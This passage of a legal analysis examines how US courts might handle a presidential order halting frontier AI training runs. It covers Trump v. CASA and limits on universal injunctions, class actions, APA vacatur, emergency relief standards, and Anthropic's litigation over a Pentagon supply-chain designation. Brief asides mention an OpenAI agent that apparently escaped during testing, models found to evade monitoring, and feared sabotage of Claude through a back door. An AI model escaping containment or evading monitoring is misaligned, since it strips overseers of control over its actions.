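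*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) criticizes this way of making policy. It describes how Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft of his June order about three hours before the ceremony, after a call from David Sacks. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that without a settled process, officials get access to models through private channels on terms that change from case to case. They quote former White House adviser Dean Ball, who called this arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless", and warn that a government with no procedure is more likely to overreach in a crisis. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, thinks the order Trump eventually signed has a similar fault, because it relies on broad discretion and is meant to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability in court.

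Informal requests are defensible, at least for short delays. Officials may learn of a dangerous flaw days before a release, when even a 30-day comment period would take too long. A company can negotiate a request more easily than an order, and officials can withdraw a request without admitting a legal mistake. OpenAI's partners kept access to GPT-5.6, whereas the formal letter to Anthropic led to a worldwide shutdown. A standing review process also has drawbacks. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that the 90-day review in the earlier draft would have slowed companies that took part. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months, perhaps more than the government's testers could handle.

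These advantages shrink as the pause gets longer. A year-long pause leaves plenty of time to publish reasons and take comments, and a company that feels too threatened to refuse a request may have no safe way to contest it. Officials could act quickly by telephone and follow the call within days with a written order that a court can review. The advocacy group ARI wants a clearly defined procedure for pausing a model's deployment in the most serious cases, and the FRONTIER Act's provisional order would cover development as well.

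## How far a court's order can reach after Trump v. CASA

If one developer sued over the example order and won, the judge would have to decide whom the ruling protects. Until 2025, district judges often issued universal injunctions, which forbid the government to enforce a measure against anyone, including people who never sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ended most such orders in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* on 27 June 2025. A judge may now give the winning developer complete relief, meaning a full remedy for its own injury, but usually can't also block enforcement against its rivals.

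### The historical argument

On the day he returned to office in January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to stop treating children born in the United States as citizens if the father was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident and the mother was in the country unlawfully or only temporarily. Judges in Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington state each barred officials from applying the order to anyone. The government asked the Supreme Court to narrow the injunctions to protect only the people, organizations and states that had sued, but did not ask it to uphold the order. The Court largely agreed, 6–3.

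Justice Barrett based the majority opinion on the Judiciary Act of 1789, in which Congress gave federal courts jurisdiction over "all suits . . . in equity". Equity was the branch of English law in which a judge could order people to do something or to stop doing it, instead of only awarding money. She reasoned as follows:

1. Under *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the 1789 act lets federal judges use only the kinds of remedy that English equity courts offered at the country's founding.
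2. Those courts decided disputes between particular parties, and their orders typically covered only those parties.
3. No remedy of that period resembled a universal injunction, so Congress never gave judges the power to issue one.

For a long time, American judges did not issue universal injunctions. Some scholars date the first one to 1963, when the D.C. Circuit protected every maker of electric motors and generators from a Labor Department decision, including companies that had not sued. Justice Barrett cited a study that found about 127 universal injunctions between 1963 and 2023, 96 of them during the four presidencies from George W. Bush to Biden.

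The challengers argued that the universal injunction grew out of the bill of peace, which let an English judge settle a dispute for a whole group, such as a lord's tenants, in one case. Barrett replied that those groups were small and close-knit, and that the judgment bound every member whether the group won or lost. When a judge denies a universal injunction, the denial binds only the people who asked for it, so others could keep suing until one judge agreed with them. In her view, the bill of peace developed into the modern class action.

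Because the ruling interprets a statute, Congress could authorize universal injunctions, though Justice Thomas warned in a concurrence that such a law would raise serious constitutional questions.

### The dissents

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson, disputed Barrett's account of the history. In some early American tax cases, a single taxpayer could stop officials from collecting an unlawful tax from an entire town. In 1913 the Supreme Court blocked enforcement of a disclosure law even against newspaper publishers who had not sued, and in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925) it upheld an order that blocked enforcement of an Oregon schooling law beyond the two schools in the case. Sotomayor also thought Barrett had misunderstood equity, which developed because judges needed remedies that the older courts lacked.

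Justice Sotomayor objected on practical grounds that the government could lose every case, decline to appeal, and keep enforcing an unlawful order against anyone who had not sued. Justice Jackson wrote separately that the ruling creates a "zone of lawlessness" in which the president may choose whether to obey the law. Justice Barrett accused Jackson of wanting "an imperial Judiciary".

Sotomayor's objection is strongest for people who can't easily go to court, such as the parents of newborns, and much weaker for frontier developers, which have lawyers and a lot of money at stake.

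### What complete relief allows

Justice Barrett used the example of a neighbor who plays loud music all night to explain complete relief. If one person on the street sues, the judge can help that person only by ordering the neighbor to turn the music down, which also helps everyone else nearby. Their benefit is incidental, and only the person who sued can go back to court to enforce the order if the noise resumes. In the citizenship case, an order covering one pregnant woman's child would fully remedy her injury, and extending it to other women's children would add nothing to her remedy.

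A judge may give the plaintiffs at most complete relief, and may give less. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, would allow an order that also benefits people outside the case only where it is "all but impossible" to help the plaintiffs alone.

Lower courts have still issued broad orders under this rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) tracked the 34 cases in which judges had issued nationwide injunctions against the second Trump administration before the ruling.

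| Status on 27 June 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nationwide injunction still in effect | 14 |
| Injunction now protects a nationwide class | 2 |
| Class injunction on hold | 1 |
| Injunction narrowed to the plaintiffs | 2 |
| Nationwide injunction on hold | 2 |
| Injunction vacated | 5 |
| Agency action vacated under the APA | 2 |
| Policy struck down by the Supreme Court | 1 |
| Case dropped, usually after the government gave in | 5 |

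*CASA* was part of the reason in only one of the five cases where courts vacated the injunction. In the following year, judges issued 16 more nationwide injunctions, nearly always after considering *CASA* and deciding that complete relief required a nationwide order.

Many of those orders concern government conduct that is hard to divide among plaintiffs. One blocked a reorganization of the Department of Health and Human Services, which a judge can't stop for one plaintiff and let proceed for another. A ban on training is easy to divide, because one company can train a model while another waits. The count is therefore a poor guide to what a judge would do about a halt.

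### One winner among five developers

Suppose the example order binds five frontier developers. One of them, based in San Francisco, rents its machines from a cloud company. It sues the Commerce Department, and the judge issues an injunction after ruling that the DPA does not authorize the ban. Only that developer may now train above the threshold. The other four would risk prosecution if they relied on the ruling, and they could not ask the judge to enforce the injunction for them.

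The department's directives also bind data-centre operators, so an injunction protecting only the developer would help it little if officials could still prosecute the cloud company for serving it. A judge could therefore forbid the department to enforce the directives against the cloud company for its work for this developer. The cloud company would benefit incidentally, as neighbors do when a court orders loud music turned down for one plaintiff, but it still couldn't rent a large cluster to the other four developers.

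The injunction would restrain the government but not order the cloud company to do anything. But if the company still refused to honor its contract, it would have trouble relying on the DPA's protection from damages, because it would no longer be obeying an enforceable directive.

The directives don't bind a chip supplier, so an injunction need not mention the supplier if the developer can already rent enough chips. But if officials had also used IEEPA to put a condition on Nvidia's imports that kept the chips out of large runs, the developer would have to challenge that condition separately. If it won, the judge could lift the condition for chips intended for this developer. The judge could lift it for all of Nvidia's imports only if nobody could tell in advance which chips would go to the developer.

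Barrett did not discuss suppliers, so these answers are inferences from her examples. A cautious judge might also give less than complete relief, such as by allowing only the run the developer described in its complaint and leaving the ban in place for later runs.

### Class actions and the birthright citizenship ruling

The quickest replacement for universal injunctions has been the class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge must find that:

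- the group is so numerous that joining every member as a plaintiff is impracticable
- its members share questions of law or fact
- the claims of those who sue are typical of the group's
- those who sue will protect the whole group fairly

The ACLU of New Jersey says the national ACLU and several partners took this route against the citizenship order immediately after *CASA*, filing *Barbara v. Trump* in New Hampshire. On 10 July 2025, 13 days after the Supreme Court's ruling, a judge provisionally certified a nationwide class of affected babies and blocked the order for all of them.

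The administration then asked the Supreme Court to take the case before an appeals court had ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara*. In June 2026 Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Barrett, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, held that the order violated the Fourteenth Amendment. JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, blocks Trump executive order in landmark ruling* (2026) reports that Kavanaugh also found the order unlawful, but only because it conflicted with a federal statute, and that Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch dissented. The decision upheld the New Hampshire ruling, so for almost a year a class injunction had the same practical effect as a universal one.

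Class actions don't always succeed. Justice Alito wrote in *CASA* that the ruling would be of "little more than minor academic interest" if judges certified nationwide classes carelessly. Four days before *CASA*, the Supreme Court paused a class injunction that limited deportations to countries other than the migrants' own. Bloomberg Law's *Post-CASA, Class Injunctions Face Heavy Burdens* (2026) describes a short Eighth Circuit ruling in January that appears to make class relief even harder to win.

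### Why five companies probably can't form a class

The five developers would satisfy most of Rule 23's requirements for a class action, but there are too few of them. The Supreme Court said in *General Telephone v. EEOC* (1980) that the rule sets no absolute minimum, but suggested that 15 members would usually be too few. In *Cypress v. Newport News General Hospital* (1967), the Fourth Circuit accepted a class of 18 Black doctors who challenged a hospital's discrimination. But the Third Circuit set aside the certification of a class of 22 drug buyers in *In re Modafinil Antitrust Litigation* (2016). It told the trial judge to consider whether such companies could join one lawsuit instead, given their resources and the size of their claims.

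Five of the best-funded companies in the country could plainly join a single suit without a class action. Their lawyers might try to add data-centre operators, universities and smaller developers to the class, since the example order applies to anyone in the United States. But organizations with no plans for a training run covered by the order would lack standing, and excluding them might leave a class not much larger than five.

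The developers may not want a class action anyway. A defeat would bind all of them, whereas in separate suits each gets its own chance. They might also disagree about the goal of the suit, and a developer that had publicly asked for a slower pace could tell the judge that the company bringing the case did not represent its interests.

### Vacatur

A judge can avoid deciding who belongs to a class by cancelling the department's action. Under Section 706 of the APA, courts "set aside" unlawful agency action. For decades many courts, especially the D.C. Circuit, have read "set aside" to mean vacatur, which ends the action for everyone. Barrett stated in a footnote that *CASA* did not decide whether that reading is correct.

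Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026), a law firm's January alert, reports that another court has held that judges may still vacate agency actions for everyone, or suspend them while a case continues. In two of the 34 cases in the table, judges eventually vacated the action instead of keeping an injunction. One concerned limits on the research overhead universities could charge the Energy Department.

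The government has disputed this reading since Biden's presidency. The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) reports that the solicitor general told the Supreme Court at a 2022 argument that courts may set aside a rule only for the parties before them. Roberts called that position "fairly radical". JD Supra's *Universal Vacatur in Transition* adds that he said appeals courts had been ordering universal vacatur all the time. Kavanaugh defended the practice at length in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), but Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett questioned it in *United States v. Texas* (2023).

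Law professor Ilan Wurman has since made a historical case against universal vacatur, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Wurman on “Set Aside”* (2026). He traces the phrase "set aside" to two laws that Congress passed on the same day in 1938, eight years before the APA. One of them, the Fair Labor Standards Act, let courts set aside a regulation only "in so far as it is applicable to the petitioner". A supporter of vacatur could reply that Congress left that limit out of the APA, and that the limit would have been unnecessary in 1938 if "set aside" already meant blocking a regulation only for the petitioner.

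A post on Notice & Comment proposes a compromise, under which a judge may vacate an agency action only if the plaintiff needs that for complete relief, such as when the agency does not regulate the injured party. This would have an odd result for a halt, because a developer would get an injunction only for itself, while a chip maker that proved the ban was reducing its sales might get the whole ban vacated, even though the developer's injury is more direct.

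The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to limit vacatur of rules under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. The Court does not appear to have ruled as of 5 December 2026, so vacatur remains available in most courts.

For the five developers, much would depend on how the Commerce Department issued the ban. If it issued one directive to the whole industry, vacatur would free all five. If it sent each company a separate directive, a judge in the San Francisco developer's case would normally vacate only that developer's, and the other four would remain in force. A president who expected lawsuits would therefore have a reason to use separate directives. Export letters already go to one company at a time, and Congress exempted them from this part of the APA in any case.

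A judge can also send a faulty action back to the agency without vacating it. Under *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), the D.C. Circuit weighs how serious the fault is against the disruption that vacatur would cause. The court could therefore leave a halt in force if its only defect was a poor explanation of the threshold, but it would be much less likely to do so if the DPA did not authorize the halt.

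### Suits by states and the tariff injunction

In *CASA* the states argued that they needed a universal injunction to protect their own interests. Families move, so a baby denied citizenship in one state may later apply for benefits in another, which would have to check where each child was born and to whom. Barrett left that argument to the lower courts. Dlugoleski (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit in July 2025 and the First Circuit in October then allowed nationwide relief again on this basis.

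States would have trouble making the same argument about a halt, even if they could show an injury. Suppose California proved that the halt reduced its tax revenue from developers based there. An injunction protecting those developers would restore that revenue, and extending it to a company in Texas wouldn't bring California any more. California also couldn't sue simply to protect its residents, because the Supreme Court held in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023) that states can't do that against the federal government.

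Businesses and states brought a similar claim against the IEEPA tariffs. In May 2025, the Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs and blocked them for all importers. It reasoned that tariffs unlawful for the plaintiffs were unlawful for everyone, and that the Constitution requires duties to be uniform throughout the country.

That August the Federal Circuit agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but vacated the injunction. It told the trade court to reconsider, in light of *CASA*, whether to grant one at all and how far it should extend. The trade court never had to decide, because the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs first.

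A developer challenging a halt would have a weaker claim to universal relief than those importers had. The Constitution doesn't require defense allocations to be uniform. The trade court's other reason, that an act unlawful for one party is unlawful for all, is hard to reconcile with *CASA*.

### Suits by associations

The five developers could obtain a single order more simply through a trade association. If all five belonged to it and it sued and won, the injunction could protect every member. Courts granted this kind of relief before *CASA*. In *Georgia v. President of the United States*, the challenge to Biden's vaccine mandate for contractors, the Eleventh Circuit narrowed a nationwide injunction but kept it for the states that had sued and for members of a builders' association.

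The government argued in *CASA* that judges may not protect members whom an association has not named, and the Court left that question open. The question mattered because the organizations had more than 680,000 members, some of whom did not want to identify themselves to immigration officials. Five developers could put their names in the complaint. A company that joined the association after the judgment might not be covered. A member that supported the halt could leave the association before the judgment or object to the suit.

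### When the other four go to court

If the developers sued separately, they could choose among several courts. A company may sue federal officials where it has its headquarters, where the events behind the suit took place or where one of the officials works. The San Francisco developer would probably file in northern California, a company based in Texas could file there, and all five could file in Washington, D.C.

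The earlier victory would not settle the issue for later plaintiffs. A private company that loses on an issue may be unable to contest it again against a new opponent, but *United States v. Mendoza* (1984) exempts the federal government from that rule. A district judge's opinion also doesn't bind other district judges, even in the same courthouse. An appeals court's decision does bind trial judges in its region, so a Ninth Circuit ruling against the halt would let a second Californian developer win quickly. A judge in Texas, which is outside the Ninth Circuit, could still uphold the halt.

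At the *CASA* argument, the government's lawyer would not promise to apply an appeals court's ruling to people who had not sued, even within that court's region, but he said the government would respect the Supreme Court's opinions as well as its judgments. The halt could therefore apply to some developers and not others until the Supreme Court ruled.

A rough calculation shows how much *CASA* changes. Suppose five developers sue separately, the government has a 60% chance of winning each suit, and the results are independent. The government then has only an 8% chance of winning all five. Before *CASA*, a single loss could have freed every developer from the order. Under *CASA* each loss frees only the developer that sued, so on average two would go free and three would stay bound. In practice, judges would be reading the same statute and one another's opinions, so the results would tend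 to go the same way. That would raise both the government's chance of winning all five suits and its chance of losing all five.

### A halt that binds only some developers

The example order is meant to make everyone stop together. An injunction covering only the San Francisco developer would undermine that purpose, and might give the company an advantage it wouldn't have had without any halt. Its four rivals could not start large runs, and it could rent the cloud capacity they would have used.

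If a court exempts one developer from the halt, how much the halt still helps depends on the danger. If each large training run carries its own risk of an accident, stopping four developers out of five still prevents most of that risk. But if the fear is that somebody will soon build a system nobody can control, the one exempt developer may be enough to bring that about, and stopping the others makes little difference to safety.

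The other four companies would argue in their own suits that the government could no longer restrain the fifth. They could say they were falling further behind it every week, which is good evidence of urgent harm. They could also argue that the ban no longer promotes the national defense when it binds only four of the five companies. That second argument would work better against a decision to renew the halt than against the original directive, because courts usually judge an agency on what it knew when it acted.

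There is a serious argument that *CASA* would still protect a halt. One hostile judge could no longer quickly block the halt for the whole industry, and the government could keep enforcing it against most developers while it appealed. Some developers might not sue. Executives who have asked for a slower pace may welcome a rule that holds back their competitors, and others may not want to antagonize an administration that buys their products and licenses their exports. A universal injunction would have let these companies train without taking a position, but under *CASA* each one has to sue the government or wait.

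*CASA* arguably barely matters here, because so few companies are involved. Millions of people would have had to sue to defeat an unlawful citizenship order one by one, but five developers can sign the same complaint on the first day. Their legal fees would be tiny compared with the cost of an idle cluster. If the department had issued a single directive, a court could also free all of them in one case by vacating it. Sohoni (2026) finds the effect of *CASA* hard to estimate, because so many other broad remedies survive and many judges were already limiting their injunctions before the decision.

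The second argument is more convincing once developers decide to fight. *CASA* might then preserve the halt for a few weeks, while the slower companies prepared their cases. The ruling matters more if most developers would rather comply, because the halt could then continue to bind the others after one company won in court. But that cooperation would be fragile, since a developer willing to pause alongside its rivals may not stay paused while one of them trains.

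A president could try to address this by adding a clause to the order under which the ban lapses for all five developers if a court frees any of them. Developers that favored a pause might find such an order easier to accept, because they would not fall behind a competitor that won in court. But the clause would also restore much of the reach that court orders lost in *CASA*, since one developer's win could end the halt for the whole industry.

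## Emergency rulings while a case is pending

The example order would expire after twelve months, and a lawsuit against it could take nearly that long to reach a final ruling. Until then, emergency rulings would determine whether developers could train models. Judges make those rulings in the first days and weeks of a case, before they have fully considered whether the government acted lawfully.

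### The pace of the tariff case

Trump signed the first of his IEEPA tariff orders on 1 February 2025, and five small businesses sued in the Court of International Trade on 14 April. That court ruled for them on 28 May. The Federal Circuit suspended the ruling the next day. In August it agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but left them in place while the government appealed. The Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026, after importers had paid the tariffs for about a year.

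Suppose a developer sued one week after the president signed the example order. The tariff case took 312 days from the businesses' complaint to the final ruling. At that pace, the Supreme Court would rule on day 319, when 46 days of the halt remained.

Courts can move faster. The Supreme Court decided the steel seizure case 55 days after Truman's order. But the government held the mills for most of that time because an appeals court suspended the trial judge's injunction the day he issued it.

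### The tests for early relief

A developer would probably ask first for a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts up to 14 days, though the judge can extend it once for the same period. The developer would then seek a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the judge decides the case. Under *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), it would have to show that:

- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction
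- the balance of hardships favors it
- an injunction is in the public interest

*Winter* itself involved national security. Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off California, because the sound could injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the disputed limits, relying on senior officers who said that crews had to practise under realistic conditions to find enemy submarines. The Court also required plaintiffs to show that harm is likely, not just possible. The Ninth Circuit still lets a plaintiff show "serious questions" about the law, instead of a likely win, if the hardships tip sharply in the plaintiff's favor, which gives a Californian developer another reason to sue there.

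If the developer won an injunction, the government would ask a higher court for a stay, which suspends a ruling during the appeal. The test for a stay, set out in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), uses nearly the same four factors as the test for an injunction. The government would now be the applicant, so it would have to make a strong showing that it was likely to win.

The developer could probably satisfy the first factor in challenging the training ban under the DPA, because it has the better reading of "allocate". It would have much more trouble challenging the export letters, where the strict ultra vires test applies. A court would not grant emergency relief on a claim that is likely to fail, even if the developer faced heavy losses.

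### Anthropic's first requests

In spring 2026, two courts weighed these factors in cases involving Anthropic, a frontier developer, and reached opposite results. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two procurement statutes.

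One of the two statutes, Section 3252 of Title 10, applies only to the Pentagon. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018, must go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) had found only one publicly reported use of either statute, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

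Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California blocked the measures before her on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. Under Hegseth's announcement, a company that used Claude for its customer service chatbot could not have worked for the military, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay.

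On 8 April 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost business from the government. But they called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and weighed it against the burden of making the military keep an unwanted supplier during an armed conflict. They did not assess who was likely to win, though they called Anthropic's challenges substantial and sped up the case.

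A court can therefore deny a developer early relief on the balance of harms alone, even if the developer has substantial arguments. But the judges' main reason would not apply to the example order, because an injunction against a training ban would not force the military to use anything.

### Weighing a claimed catastrophe

A developer could document its losses with power contracts, plans for the delayed model and the cost of idle machines. It could not recover those losses under the APA, which does not allow damages. The wartime gold mine case would also help the developer, because the Supreme Court refused to compensate the mine owners, which suggests that a developer would go unpaid too. The government would reply that the machines can do other work, that the training run can start a year later, and that every American rival has to wait as well.

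The harder question is how to compare those losses with a disaster that officials say might happen. Judge Richard Posner offered a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning the case, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it.

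In a hypothetical case, the developer has a 70% chance of winning and would lose $5 billion from the halt. Officials estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance that the training run leads to a disaster costing $10 trillion, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. The developer's loss multiplied by its 70% chance of winning is $3.5 billion. The expected disaster loss multiplied by the government's 30% chance of winning is $3 billion, so the developer gets its injunction. If officials put the chance of disaster at 1 in 500, the government's figure doubles to $6 billion and the developer is denied the injunction.

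Nobody can measure the next model well enough to say which estimate is right. Even a very unlikely disaster would also outweigh any business loss if it were large enough, so a judge who applied the formula mechanically might never block a halt. But judges seldom calculate this way, and they would more likely ask for evidence that the danger could arise during the months an injunction would last.

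The government would do better to stress that wrongly delaying a training run is easier to correct than wrongly allowing one, since the developer can start the run later but a judge can't recall a model that has escaped. The developer would answer that training a model is not the same as releasing it. A judge might accept both points and let the run proceed on condition that the developer secures the weights, reports test results and releases nothing before the final ruling. Those conditions would protect better against misuse by customers than against a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agent did in July.

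The developer's best precedents are the eviction and workplace vaccine rulings, which the Supreme Court issued on emergency applications. OSHA had estimated that its vaccine rule would save more than 6,500 lives in six months, but the majority said that weighing such tradeoffs was not its role. In the eviction case, it wrote that agencies may not "act unlawfully even in pursuit of desirable ends". The Court blocked the eviction ban 23 days after officials issued it, although COVID-19 cases were rising. Evidence of danger may not keep the halt in force if judges think the president probably lacks the power to order it, but that evidence could decide the emergency ruling if they find the statute hard to interpret.

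### Deference to officials on danger

Courts often accept the government's account of a security threat without much proof. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), Americans wanted to teach two groups on the US terrorism list to pursue their aims peacefully. The Supreme Court upheld a law that made such help a crime. It accepted the government's view that the teaching could free the groups' resources for violence, and it refused to demand hard proof of a threat that was difficult to assess. Government lawyers would argue that courts also shouldn't demand hard proof of the danger from a model that nobody has trained yet. But in *Holder*, Congress had found that any support for such groups assists their violence, and it has made no comparable finding about AI training.

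In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld limits on entry from several mostly Muslim countries. Despite Trump's earlier statements about Muslims, the Court asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to its stated security purpose. That lenient test comes from immigration law, and a developer would argue that it does not cover domestic private business. But the D.C. Circuit cited *Hawaii* outside immigration in its April order on Anthropic.

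Courts limit their deference when the government's stated reason looks false. In the census case, *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Supreme Court found that the stated reason for the citizenship question, enforcing the Voting Rights Act, did not match the evidence of how Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had reached the decision. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* proposes a way to reconcile that case with *Hawaii*. Courts would defer to operational judgments, such as whether the army should use Claude. When officials use a security power to impose a penalty, courts would look more closely at whether the stated danger fits the measure and whether the record supports it.

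A halt fits neither category neatly. It is not an operational decision about the government's own equipment, but it also does not punish anyone in particular, because it applies to every large training run. The main objection to searching for hidden motives comes from Justice Thomas, who warned in the census case that political opponents can always accuse officials of bad faith. A developer could avoid that objection by focusing on what the DPA means, a question on which courts owe no deference to the government's view of the danger.

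### The final rulings on Anthropic's designation

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, which officials wrote after the government had taken two of its three measures. Officials had feared that Anthropic could sabotage Claude through a back door. By August they no longer claimed that Anthropic had such access, and they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

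The officials' conduct also contradicted the danger they claimed. Hegseth had earlier threatened to use the DPA, which implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, and his department was still negotiating a contract with the company immediately after the designation. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them publicly. She also held that they had denied it a fair process and exceeded their authority under Section 3252, but she rejected Anthropic's ultra vires claim against Trump's directive.

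Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Thayer had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit.

On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel took a view closer to Thayer's and upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the majority considered that enough to meet the definition. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted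 because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant only subversive acts carried out by deception, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court. In her view, openly enforcing a contract is not manipulation.

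The two rulings can coexist because Section 3252 has a narrower definition that refers to an "adversary". The panel said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that statute. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by 5 December, so the FASCSA designation remains in force.

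The government could distinguish the California ruling from a challenge to a halt more easily than it first seems. The concession that Claude was no riskier than its rivals was damaging because officials had singled out Anthropic, and an order covering every large training run would not single out one company. The D.C. Circuit ruling has limited value for the government because it concerned what the Pentagon and its contractors may use in military systems. Its treatment of procedure could matter more. The majority excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic later received the evidence and had a chance to respond. A developer challenging a halt might therefore gain little from a procedural mistake that officials can correct within weeks.

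### Evidence for each side

The government could give the judge classified assessments to read in private. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell its wind farms had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. This secrecy favors the government, because a judge has difficulty testing a report that only one side has read. Classified intelligence would be more convincing as evidence of foreign spying than as evidence of what an unbuilt model could do.

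Independent tests could fill part of that gap. If outside evaluators had found that existing models evade monitoring or help people attack computer networks, and that these abilities grow with computation, the government could argue that the next generation will be worse. A developer would reply that officials could test the finished model before its release. The government would need to collect the test results before issuing the ban, to avoid the problem Lin found with the late memo.

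The developers' own warnings may be the hardest evidence for them to explain. Rozenshtein quotes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei argued that the government should have "the power to block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks. Amodei was writing about release, not training, and also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions. Even so, a chief executive who has asked for a slower pace will find it hard to argue that a one-year delay would be a disaster. The D.C. Circuit already used Amodei's statements in this way in its April order, which cited his public assurance that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of customers unaffected and his remark to employees that Claude had reached second place in the app store.

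A developer's best evidence would come from the government's files. If officials let one favored company train above the threshold while claiming that any such run could be catastrophic, a judge would have good reason to doubt the claim.

### The Supreme Court's emergency record

The losing side in an appeals court could apply to the Supreme Court for an emergency ruling. The Trump administration has usually won such applications:

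| Count | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ballotpedia | To 1 October 2025 | 19 of 23 decided applications fully granted (83%) |
| Bloomberg Law | January 2025 to January 2026 | 21 of 27 orders favorable (78%) |
| Brennan Center | To 3 March 2026 | About 80% success in more than 30 applications |

The figures come from Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court has granted 83% of the Trump administration's requests* (2025), Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* and the Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (2026). SCOTUSblog separately counted substantive emergency applications and found that the Court granted 46% during Trump's first term, 31% under Biden and 67% so far in Trump's second term.

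These rates probably overstate the government's chances of keeping a halt in force. The solicitor general chooses which defeats to take to the Court, and Bloomberg Law left out applications that the justices put off deciding, such as the one on firing Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve. Many of the successes concerned immigration or the government's own staff and spending. In December 2025 the Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Chicago, and two months later it struck down the tariffs.

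In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), the Supreme Court told lower courts to take its interim orders into account in similar disputes, but those orders often contain little reasoning. According to SCOTUSblog's *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack* (2026), majority opinions and orders on substantive applications in the 2024 term averaged 732 words, while dissents averaged 2,731. A short order that kept the halt in force might leave trial judges unsure whether the justices had accepted the government's reading of "allocate" or only its account of the danger.

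### When the halt ends before the case

Federal courts can decide only live disputes. A case becomes moot when a ruling could no longer change anything for the parties, and a developer's suit would ordinarily become moot when the twelve-month halt ended. In 2017, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Trump's second travel ban after its entry restrictions expired, and it vacated the appeals court's ruling against the restrictions. If a ruling against the halt were vacated in the same way, the next developer could not rely on it as precedent.

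| Measure | Time until a court first ruled against it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | 22 days | The Supreme Court ruled after 55 days |
| IEEPA tariffs, 2025 | 116 days | The Supreme Court ruled after 384 days |
| Export letter to Anthropic, 2026 | No ruling | The government withdrew it after 18 days |

A developer could rely on an exception for disputes that are likely to recur but end before courts can decide them. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court considered two years too short for courts to finish, so a twelve-month halt should qualify. The developer would also have to show a reasonable expectation that it would face the same restriction again. It could cite a president's statements about renewing the halt as evidence, but that expectation might no longer be reasonable if a new president opposed the halt.

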